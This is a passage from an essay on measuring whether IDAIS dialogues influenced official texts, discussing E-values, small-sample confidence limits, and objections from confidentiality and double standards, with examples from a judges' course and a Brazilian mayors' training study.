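A small sample weakens the result further. Suppose a team finds that 9 of 20 dialogue ideas and 10 of 80 other ideas reached official texts. The ratio is again 3.6, but the lower limit of its 95% confidence interval is about 1.7. VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating the E-value for that limit, and here it is only 2.8.

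The E-value has no threshold for success, and it doesn't correct for selection or measurement error. A researcher who collected only matches, or whose coders attributed every mention of human control to IDAIS, could get a high E-value from worthless data. A low E-value means the evidence for influence is weak, but it doesn't show that the dialogue had no influence.

### The objection from confidentiality

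Organisers may reply that these tests are impossible because dialogues depend on confidentiality. Officials and scientists speak freely when they know nobody will publish their remarks, and a note-taker who marks every new idea might make them more careful.

Most of these designs don't need minutes, which organisers have good reason to keep confidential. The dataset uses published statements and official texts, and the hurricane study needed only public programmes and publications. Organisers can keep a list of new details sealed for ten years, and they don't need to record who suggested each one. Schuett and colleagues protected their respondents by collecting names separately from opinions, and 33 of the 51 still agreed to have their names published.

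Records can also become available once they are less sensitive. The judges' course had been controversial from its early years, so its organisers had some reason to be discreet. The Intercept (2018) reports that the researchers who studied the course obtained its full attendance records from George Mason University. They matched these to 380,000 appeal court cases and a million sentencing decisions.

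Some evidence will remain unavailable, especially in China and where the influence came through private conversations. In those cases, organisers can reasonably ask donors to trust their judgement, but they can't also present the influence as an established fact.

### The objection from double standards

Few people who give policy advice face tests like these, so it would be unfair to dismiss IDAIS for failing one. Think tanks routinely claim credit for laws on the basis of a meeting and a similar paragraph. Academic standards can be loose too. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, discuss a sample of 69 papers from journals that had also published E-values. Of these, 52 apparently did not discuss unmeasured common causes.

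But the remedy for that unfairness is to doubt the other claims as well. Researchers have sometimes met the higher standard. Hjort and colleagues found that a session for mayors influenced policy in Brazil, but about a third of municipalities sent reminder letters without it. If roughly 42% of the municipalities whose mayors attended sent the letters, about three-quarters of those that sent them would probably have done so anyway. An organiser who counted every one as a success would have exaggerated the session's effect about fourfold.

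More modest claims need less evidence. An organiser who says that a meeting helped Chinese and American scientists understand each other can support this by asking them. But sceptics who say that a law would have been the same without a dialogue need as much evidence as organisers who say the dialogue changed it, and the dataset would test both claims.
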